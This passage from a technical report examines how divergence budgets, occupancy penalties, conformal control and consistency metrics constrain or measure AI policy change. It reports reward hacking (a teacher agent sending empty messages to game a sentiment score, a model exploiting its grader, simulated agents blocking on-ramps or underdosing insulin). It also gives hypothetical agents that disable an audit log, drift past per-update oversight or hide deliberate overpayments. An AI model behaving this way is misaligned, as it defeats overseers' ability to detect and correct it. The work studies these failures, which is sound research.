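All three measures place C closer to the reference than D, even though only C ever makes a forbidden refund. The reference makes forbidden refunds in 1% of cases, so a policy that continues to make them at that rate does not diverge from it in that respect. If the other actions keep their relative proportions, eliminating forbidden refunds produces a divergence of 0.010 nats, while doubling their rate produces only 0.004.

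The two directions of the KL divergence average over different behaviour. KL(π₀‖π) averages over the reference's actions, and it is infinite if the policy never takes an action that the reference sometimes takes. Each of the four policies drops at least one such action, so the reversed measure is infinite for all of them, including A, which drops only the forbidden refund.

The usual direction, KL(π‖π₀), is infinite when the policy does something the reference never does. This suits an overseer worried about new behaviour, but lost behaviour adds little to the total. If the reference agent stopped escalating cases and spread that 19% proportionally across its other actions, its divergence would be only 0.21 nats, even though the employer may have relied on escalation to catch the difficult cases.

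### What a divergence budget allows

Developers often limit divergence during training, either with a fixed budget or by subtracting a multiple of the divergence from the reward. Suppose the reference policy takes a disastrous action once in a million cases, and the developer allows a divergence of 1 nat. The cheapest way to raise the action's probability from *p* to *q* leaves the proportions among all other actions unchanged, and it costs

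$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If *p* is one in a million, a budget of 1 nat allows *q*, the probability of the disastrous action, to rise to about 9.5%. A budget of 0.1 nats still allows 1.2%, and 13.8 nats allows the agent to take the action every time.

Under a χ² budget of 1, the probability of the same action could rise only to about 0.1%. A total variation budget of 0.095 would allow a probability of 9.5% even for an action that the reference never takes, whereas any finite KL budget rules out such an action.

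For a run of many steps, the divergences add up:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{run}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right]$$

The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio, but they still affect how often the policy reaches each state. In the earlier example, the refund agent has to decide whether to pay in 54% of runs, and it pays in half of those. If training raises the probability of payment to 0.9, the divergence is 0.37 nats at that decision and 0.20 nats in total for the run. Better packaging that halves the damage rate would also halve the total.

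A limit on average divergence per token allows more total divergence in longer texts. At 0.005 nats per token, the total can reach 1 nat over 200 tokens and 10 nats over 2,000. A policy can concentrate all of this divergence in one decision, and 10 nats is enough to raise an action's probability from one in a million to 76%.

Much of a language model's divergence may also reflect wording. Suppose the reference policy approves a request in one of eight equally likely phrasings, and training leaves only one. The divergence over texts is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, although the action has not changed. That is twice the divergence required for the disastrous action to reach 9.5%.

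Grouping texts into actions cannot raise the divergence, a result called the data-processing inequality. A small total over tokens therefore guarantees an equally small total over actions, but a large one may only reflect a new style. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same inequality to robots whose controllers turn random noise into movements. The method adapts a robot by changing only the noise, so the divergence of the noise sets an upper limit on the divergence of the movements. Noise far from its original distribution did no harm in simulation, but on real robots it was associated with unsafe motions and emergency stops.

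### Divergence as a gauge of optimisation

Divergence became a common gauge of how hard a developer has optimised a model. Much of the evidence goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller proxy reward models learned from most of these labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score *R*:

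$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the optimisation method, the size of the proxy and its training data. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its divergence is usually given as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The formula follows from ranking each answer by *u*, the share of reference answers that score no higher. For reference answers, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of *n* it has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The log ratio of the two densities is therefore log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*, and log *u* averages −1/*n* for the best of *n*. The divergence is 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples and 10.0 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula from data up to 1,000 samples and confirmed its prediction up to 60,000.

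The derivation assumes that the same answer almost never appears twice among the samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model chooses between two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, but the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is nearly exact when *n*² times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1. This often holds for long texts but not for a choice among a few actions.

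If a scorer gives forbidden refunds the highest score and all the refund agent's other actions the same lower score, choosing the best of 100 draws from the reference policy raises the rate of forbidden refunds from 1% to 63%. The true divergence is 2.27 nats, but the formula gives 3.62. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also states the formula as an upper bound, though researchers still use it as the conventional scale.

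Equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain, and they advise against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with little divergence. The relationship between divergence and reward has held up better within a single method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

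*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how large the divergence budget should be. It models optimisation as picking the best of many answers whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with a budget of *K* can then gain at most σ√(2*K*) on average. The gain is also limited by the data, because *M* preference comparisons provide limited information about which answers are good. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of *K* and log *M*, so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

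Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. The predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the logarithm fitted that proxy slightly better. The results concern average reward, so they don't give a budget that keeps a rare forbidden action rare.

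### When the reference is an imitation

The reference policy for a language model is usually a model trained to predict human text. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to such a model and still behave unlike the people the model imitates.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator keeps KL(people‖imitator) small, and the later constraint limits KL(policy‖imitator), but neither limits KL(policy‖people). Suppose the employer's staff never make forbidden refunds, and an imitator matches them except that it makes such refunds in 1% of cases. KL(people‖imitator) is then 0.01 nats. If the policy is identical to the imitator, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero but KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

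The main argument concerns an idealised imitator that averages the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the behaviour it has seen, giving shorter programs more weight. Suppose it has watched staff handle a million complaints, none in a foreign currency. One program that fits this record never exceeds the refund limit. Another stays within the limit until the first foreign-currency complaint and then pays whatever the customer asks. The record cannot rule out the second program, because both predict the same behaviour so far.

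Simple departures of this kind keep the most weight. Each extra bit of program length halves a program's weight, so a departure that takes 20 extra bits to describe keeps about a millionth of the weight of the program it departs from, however long the record. A reward-seeking policy can exploit this by behaving normally until the new situation arises and then acting as the departing program would. The total divergence is about 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, however long the agent continues, because after a few steps the imitator predicts the same behaviour and later steps add almost nothing.

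The remaining premise is that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple to describe, because a short program can search for whatever earns the most. Cohen and colleagues combine these premises to prove that, after any event that has never happened before, there is a policy with nearly maximal reward whose divergence from the imitator is bounded by a few description lengths, mainly those of the reward and the event. The bound does not depend on how cautious the demonstrators were, or directly on how much data they supplied. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain unseen, but the complexity of the simplest unseen event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

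The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can fit within a modest budget only if near-maximal reward is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues take that premise from earlier theoretical work on agents with flawed rewards. They don't recommend replacing KL with total variation. Under a total variation limit, only actions that are optimal for the flawed reward gain probability, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

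### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether a real model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated a reply as more positive. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The researchers had found an ordinary KL penalty hard to tune, so they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed total divergence per conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

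With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few messages, after which the base model was itself likely to continue with empty ones. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of it on shifting towards empty messages but could not make every message empty.

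When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the teacher sent empty messages about as often with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It also judged the base model's teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent's in 96% of pairs and the 10-nat agent's in 71%. In this case, the less varied behaviour was also judged worse.

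A policy with a divergence of 10 nats can always do something that the reference does in only one of every e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned from. This is their judgement, as they did not count such conversations in the training data.

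They also note that the theorem concerns an idealised imitator that no one can build, and that the language model was too weak to test it directly. The experiment showed a reward-seeking policy turning a predictive model towards a simple behaviour with little divergence from the reference policy. They say it did not confirm that high-reward policies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

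Their proposed remedy is a "pessimistic" imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model of the refund staff gives the four actions probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, and another gives 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0. These add up to 0.90, and in the remaining 10% of cases it asks a person for help. If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the staff do, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the staff.

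No one knew how to compute this imitator for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They add that the method may limit superhuman performance and that the agent will sometimes ask for help instead of acting.

In later training experiments, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applied pessimism to the reward instead of the imitator. With an ordinary proxy reward, a KL penalty greatly improved the trained policy, but with the pessimistic reward, the policy did better without one.

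In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a KL penalty exploited its grader in 49.8% of cases under one prompt prefix. A strong penalty suppressed the exploitation but also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. The penalty does not distinguish a useful new behaviour from a harmful one when both are equally unlikely under the reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit the KL penalty.

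### Where the actions lead

Small differences in actions can accumulate into large differences in outcomes. Suppose an agent can switch off an audit log on any of 100 days, after which the log stays off. The reference policy switches it off with probability 0.001 a day and a new policy with probability 0.03. While the log is on, the two policies diverge by only 0.07 nats a day. After 100 days, the log is off in 10% of runs under the reference policy and 95% under the new one. The total divergence of 2.3 nats reflects this difference, but the average over all 100 days is 0.02 nats a day, which would look negligible.

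*Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues, 2026) cites a known bound on how far apart the states visited by two policies can be. The bound is the number of steps multiplied by the largest divergence in any single state. For the audit log it is 7.3 nats, which is too loose to rule out much. The paper therefore compares policies by the states they visit.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply this idea to preventing reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward it was trained on and badly on what its designers wanted. They use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state:

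$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big(p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots\big)$$

Here *p*ₜ is the probability that the policy is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *t*. The discount γ is below 1, so later steps get less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1.

A reward can be called a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations a base policy visits. Optimising the proxy can lead a new policy into situations where the correlation breaks down. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed was a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving. A policy that maximised average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

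Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy and *r* as the correlation between the two rewards,

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. With a χ² divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 1.75. With a divergence of 16, the bound falls to −0.5, so it no longer rules out harm. There is also a proof that almost no penalty on action distributions can give such a guarantee.

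In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put weight on the cost of insulin, and one trained policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision. The shortfalls accumulated, and the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The two policies therefore had very different occupancy measures even though their action distributions were similar.

Choosing χ² over KL matters for actions that the base policy rarely takes. If a policy makes an action 100 times more likely, KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 4.6, while χ² uses the ratio itself. KL therefore grows slowly with such departures, and a large reward can outweigh it. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a language model that produced nonsensical text under a KL penalty and sensible text under a χ² penalty.

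They compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training seeds at the best-performing penalty strength. Higher values are better, and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
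| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |

Penalising actions prevented the worst results in every environment, but it barely changed the pandemic score and slightly worsened the glucose score relative to the base policy. Occupancy penalties improved on the base policy in all four environments where they applied. The chatbot gives a single answer to each prompt, so the two kinds of penalty are the same there. A χ² penalty raised its score to 16.94, a small gain over the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between action and occupancy penalties to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

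The occupancy results in the table count states and actions together. A version that counted only states did worse in traffic, where its χ² penalty scored −2.18, below either penalty on actions. Occupancy is also harder to measure, because the researchers had to train a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. They used the true reward to identify the best penalty strength, and a developer would not normally have that reward. But the occupancy and χ² penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalties on actions.

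### A reference that moves

All of these limits use a fixed reference. Some training algorithms instead limit each update's divergence from a recent version of the policy. Gao and colleagues note that PPO, the algorithm they used, does this implicitly. They also note that, without an explicit penalty, divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

A simple case reproduces this growth. Suppose a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction, and each update shifts the mean by a vector *v*. Each update then diverges from the previous policy by |*v*|²/2. After *K* updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by *Kv*, so the divergence from the starting policy is *K*²|*v*|²/2. With a shift of length 0.1, the divergence per update is 0.005 nats. Over a hundred updates, these divergences sum to 0.5 nats,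 but the final policy diverges from the starting policy by 50 nats. A limit on each update therefore sets no fixed limit on the total change.

The refund agent can drift in the same way. If each update doubles the rate of forbidden refunds and scales down the probabilities of the other actions in proportion, six updates take the rate from 1% to 64%. No update diverges from the previous version by more than 0.22 nats, but the final policy diverges from the original reference by 2.30 nats. An overseer who approves each version by comparing it with the previous one would see only the small divergences.

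### Calibrating change to a stated risk

An employer is more likely to know that forbidden refunds must stay below 5% of cases than to know how many nats of divergence to allow. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, offer a way to translate a stated risk into a limit on change. Their method starts with a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π that nobody has yet deployed. It combines them by capping the probability of each action at β times its probability under the safe policy:

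$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a|x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi(a|x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a|x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the context, such as a customer's complaint, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy. Suppose the refund agent's reference policy counts as safe, and an optimised policy gives the four actions probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50. With β at 2, the cap reduces the forbidden refund's value from 0.50 to 0.02. The four values then add up to 0.52, so after rescaling the agent makes forbidden refunds in 3.8% of cases. With β at 5, it makes them in 9.1% of cases. A tolerance of 5% therefore allows a β of up to about 2.6.

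The employer doesn't know in advance which answers will break a rule, so the method estimates the risk from past cases handled by the safe policy. It weights each case by how many times likelier the new policy is than the safe one to take the same action. A past overpayment that the new policy would make three times likelier counts three times as much, before the weights are rescaled. The method also adds a term for the next, unseen case and assumes the worst possible loss there. It then raises β from the safest value and stops when the estimated risk first exceeds the tolerance. Trying every value and keeping the highest one that looked safe would favour values whose risk had been underestimated by chance.

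If α is the tolerance and losses lie between 0 and *B*, the theorem guarantees

$$\text{expected loss} \;\leq\; \alpha + \max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were replaced. The safe policy must already meet the tolerance. Both policies must give some probability to the same set of actions, and the developer must be able to calculate those probabilities. The kinds of cases that arrive must also stay the same. Prinster and colleagues prove the guarantee for exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so their implementation approximates them.

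The policy method was tested on two kinds of task. In the first, a learning system chose which data records to train on, and some records were off limits. The method kept violations near the 20% tolerance on three datasets while prediction error fell, in some cases below the error of an unrestricted system.

In the second, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of biomolecular design. Over 80% of its proposals eventually broke the constraints without control, but with control the rate followed the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% slightly improved the best designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. These tolerances suit a search for good candidates, where a failed attempt does little harm. An agent that makes payments would need a far lower tolerance and enough past cases to estimate it. A separate experiment used a related method to filter false claims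 out of medical answers without changing the policy that wrote them.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Prinster and colleagues point out that it gives less assurance that a particular action is safe in a particular context. A refund agent could meet a 5% tolerance while overpaying every customer in a group that sends 5% of the complaints, if it overpaid no one else.

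## Variation in one policy across repeated runs and reworded prompts

Computing exact entropies and divergences requires a policy's probabilities, which companies often withhold for the models they host. An overseer can still run a model several times on the same task, with both identical and reworded prompts, and compare the results. This measures variation within one trained policy, not how a retrained version would behave.

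### Why identical requests can give different results

Even at a temperature of zero, a hosted model's runs can differ because changes in batch size alter the rounding in its calculations. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also point out that processors can schedule parts of the calculation differently each time.

The order of addition can change a rounded sum. A calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real processors keep more digits, so their rounding errors change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an agent, the effects can grow, because changing one word in a search query can return different web pages, and every later step then starts from a different state.

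In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), GPT-4o-mini chose remedies for consumer complaints at a temperature of zero, then decided identical texts again later. The two decisions matched in 97.2% of cases. An agent that takes many steps has more opportunities to diverge than a model making one simple decision.

### Scoring outcomes and action sequences

Rabanser and colleagues ran two benchmarks on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated airline customer. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

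Each agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. Reasoning models didn't allow it and ran at their default settings, so their results may include variation from ordinary sampling. Agents working on GAIA also used the live web, which can change between runs. The scores therefore reflect the policy together with its server and environment.

For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, the outcome consistency is

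$$C_{\text{out}} = (2p-1)^2$$

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². An agent with four successes in five runs has *p* = 0.8 and scores 0.36. With three successes it scores 0.04. With five failures, *p* is zero and the agent scores 1, the same as for five successes.

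Agents with the same accuracy can have different consistency scores. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60% chance of succeeding on every task. The first has a consistency of 1 and the second only 0.04. An employer could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second could fail on any task.

Five runs give a rough estimate that tends to be too high. An agent whose success on every task is a coin toss should score zero, but over five runs its average score is 0.20, because a few runs rarely split evenly. The consistency score also depends partly on accuracy, because its average can't fall below (2 × accuracy − 1)². An agent that is 10% accurate scores at least 0.64, while one that is 50% accurate can score anything from 0 to 1.

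Two agents can reach the same outcome by different routes, so Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions in every pair of runs:

$$C_{\text{mix}} = 1 - \text{average JSD} \qquad C_{\text{order}} = 1 - \text{average}\left(\frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of longer run}}\right)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares how often each type of action occurs in the two runs. It averages the KL divergence of each run's frequencies from the midpoint between them. With logarithms to base 2, it lies between 0 and 1. The number of edits is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one run's sequence of actions into the other's.

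Suppose that in one run the refund agent looks up an order, checks the policy and pays, and in another it swaps the first two steps. The mix of actions is identical, so *C*<sub>mix</sub> is 1. Two substitutions turn one sequence into the other, so *C*<sub>order</sub> is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The difference probably has no effect on the customer.

A consequential difference can have much less effect on these scores. Suppose two runs share their first 19 actions, and the agent then issues its only refund in one run and its only refusal in the other. Both trajectory scores are 0.95. If the action types are just tool names, a $50 refund and an $80 refund also count as the same action. Runs can therefore have high trajectory consistency even when they differ in the one step an overseer cares about, and low consistency may only reflect harmless changes of order.

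Rabanser and colleagues also measured how much the cost of a task varied between successful runs. This variation matters for budgeting, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent acted differently towards the customer.

### Consistency and capability

Outcome consistency was low across the models, and many agents that could solve a task did not solve it every time. Even an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs has only a 33% chance of succeeding on five attempts in a row, although its chance of succeeding at least once in those five is 99.97%.

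An overall reliability score for agents improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The score combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but say that differences in difficulty and evaluation method may also explain the gap.

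Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. Low accuracy may also contribute, since a small model that fails most tasks is bound to look fairly consistent. Similarly, some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they failed every time.

The agents chose similar types of action across runs but in different orders, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". They interpret it as a weakness in planning. How much the order matters to an overseer depends on the task. Checking two databases in either order may make no difference, but checking a customer's identity after making a payment defeats the purpose of the check.

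### Sensitivity to reworded instructions

To test how rewording affects accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original prompts and capped the result at 1. They ran similar tests with simulated tool failures and changes to data formats.

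Most models scored near the maximum despite the failures and format changes. Sensitivity to paraphrase varied much more. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. A reworded airline request still leads to a small set of possible tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps may compound the error.

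A ratio of accuracies can miss changes in behaviour. If an agent solves 13 of the 26 airline tasks with the original prompts and only the other 13 with the paraphrases, its accuracy is 50% both times and its robustness is perfect, even though every outcome has changed. To measure latitude, an overseer would need to compare outcomes task by task and repeat each prompt, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for an effect of wording.

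### Confidence and rule violations

Variation is easier to manage if an agent can indicate which of its runs are likely to have failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration measures whether these ratings match success rates, so that tasks rated at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether successful tasks receive higher ratings than failed ones. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which results to check.

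Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. On τ-bench, all the agents were still overconfident, and only the newer Claude models improved, modestly. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but most models' ratings there were still no better than chance for choosing which results to accept. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably and worsened in some of the newest models.

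Rabanser and colleagues examined rule violations separately. GPT-4o read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken rules such as verifying a customer's identity, charging the correct amount and making only authorised changes. It also rated the severity of errors. The safety score is

$$S = 1 - \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The newest leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. These results depend on a language model's judgement, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation.

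They kept safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a high average. They therefore recommend treating any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit, however consistent the agent is.

The same objection applies to the safety score. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Consistency scores don't distinguish harmful from harmless behaviour either. Policy B of the refund agent, which makes a forbidden refund in every case, would get perfect consistency scores for both outcomes and actions.

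The study used one software framework for each benchmark, and other frameworks could give different results. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### Errors that vary and errors that persist

Consistency scores treat repeated success and repeated failure alike. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look only at errors and ask how much of a model's error is the same each time. They divide it into two parts:

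$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average distance between individual answers and that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training many models, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied the sampling and, for some tasks, the examples in the prompt. They define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

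$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

where the sums run over the questions. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means that all its error comes from variation around a correct average.

For a choice among actions, one version of the calculation gives the chosen action a value of 1 and every other action 0, then adds up the squared differences. Suppose the refund agent should escalate a complaint but sometimes overpays instead, through one large refund, two smaller refunds or a store credit.

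| Behaviour | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes one large refund | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always overpays, using the three forms equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Escalates in half of runs, makes one large refund in the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Escalates in 99% of runs, makes one large refund in the rest | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version for multiple-choice questions that replaces squared distances with KL divergences, and found that the different versions gave qualitatively similar results. They collected at least 30 answers per question unless they noted otherwise. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge, they got these by sampling three answers with each of ten sets of examples.

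They also used SWE-bench, in which agents fix software bugs and unit tests check the results, and asked models how they would act in situations relevant to AI safety. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. For open-ended safety questions, which have no single correct answer, they measured only how much numerical representations of the answers varied. Like semantic entropy, this measure compares texts rather than actions.

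In all of these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions an agent took. Questions that prompt long reasoning tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They split these answers at the median reasoning length and found that errors were more incoherent in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both. This controls for question difficulty but doesn't show that long reasoning causes the variation, because a model may reason for longer in the runs where it could easily reach any of several answers.

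Deliberately increasing the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions such as payments, which take effect each time an agent performs them.

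The effect of model size depended on the task. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy MMLU questions but tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimises a function step by step. Bias and variance both fell as these networks grew, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

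### From varied errors to a claim about goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems behave like optimisers of a fixed goal, and that random deviations accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them. They did not test either mechanism. The first argument also depends on what training selects for, because developers don't pick a system at random.

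The measurements support the narrower claim that these models' errors often differ from run to run on difficult tasks with a known correct answer. Repeated runs can reveal such errors, and voting can sometimes remove them. A claim about goals would require several further inferences.

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise when a model becomes less reliable but no less biased. If bias² stays at 0.05 and variance grows from 0.05 to 0.15, error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

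A rare error also counts mostly as variance, even if it always takes the same form. In the table, an agent that makes one large refund in 1% of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.99. The figure would be the same whether the refund was a random slip or a deliberate theft that the other 99% of runs were meant to hide.

Some apparent variance may be a fixed response to context. Suppose an agent overpays whenever the prompt contains a certain example and never otherwise. An experimenter who varies the examples and pools the answers will record variance, even though anyone who knew the trigger could predict exactly when the agent overpays. Comparing variation across repeated runs of the same prompt with variation between prompts would reveal the pattern.

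Measured incoherence also depends on how errors are categorised. An agent that overpays in every run, but by three different methods, has an error-incoherence of 0.33. Grouping the methods as "overpayment" reduces it to zero. A policy that pursues one goal by several methods can therefore look incoherent if the observer categorises its behaviour by method.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks had no meaningful bias of the second kind, which is perhaps the most important limit on their results. Where the training objective is wrong, they worry that the second kind would come to dominate as more capable models reduce the first. For example, a refund agent trained to close as many cases as possible might pursue that objective very consistently. Their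 results therefore lead them to emphasise reward hacking and badly specified goals more, though either problem can occur even in a model with high error-incoherence on exam questions.

### One complaint in thirty-six styles

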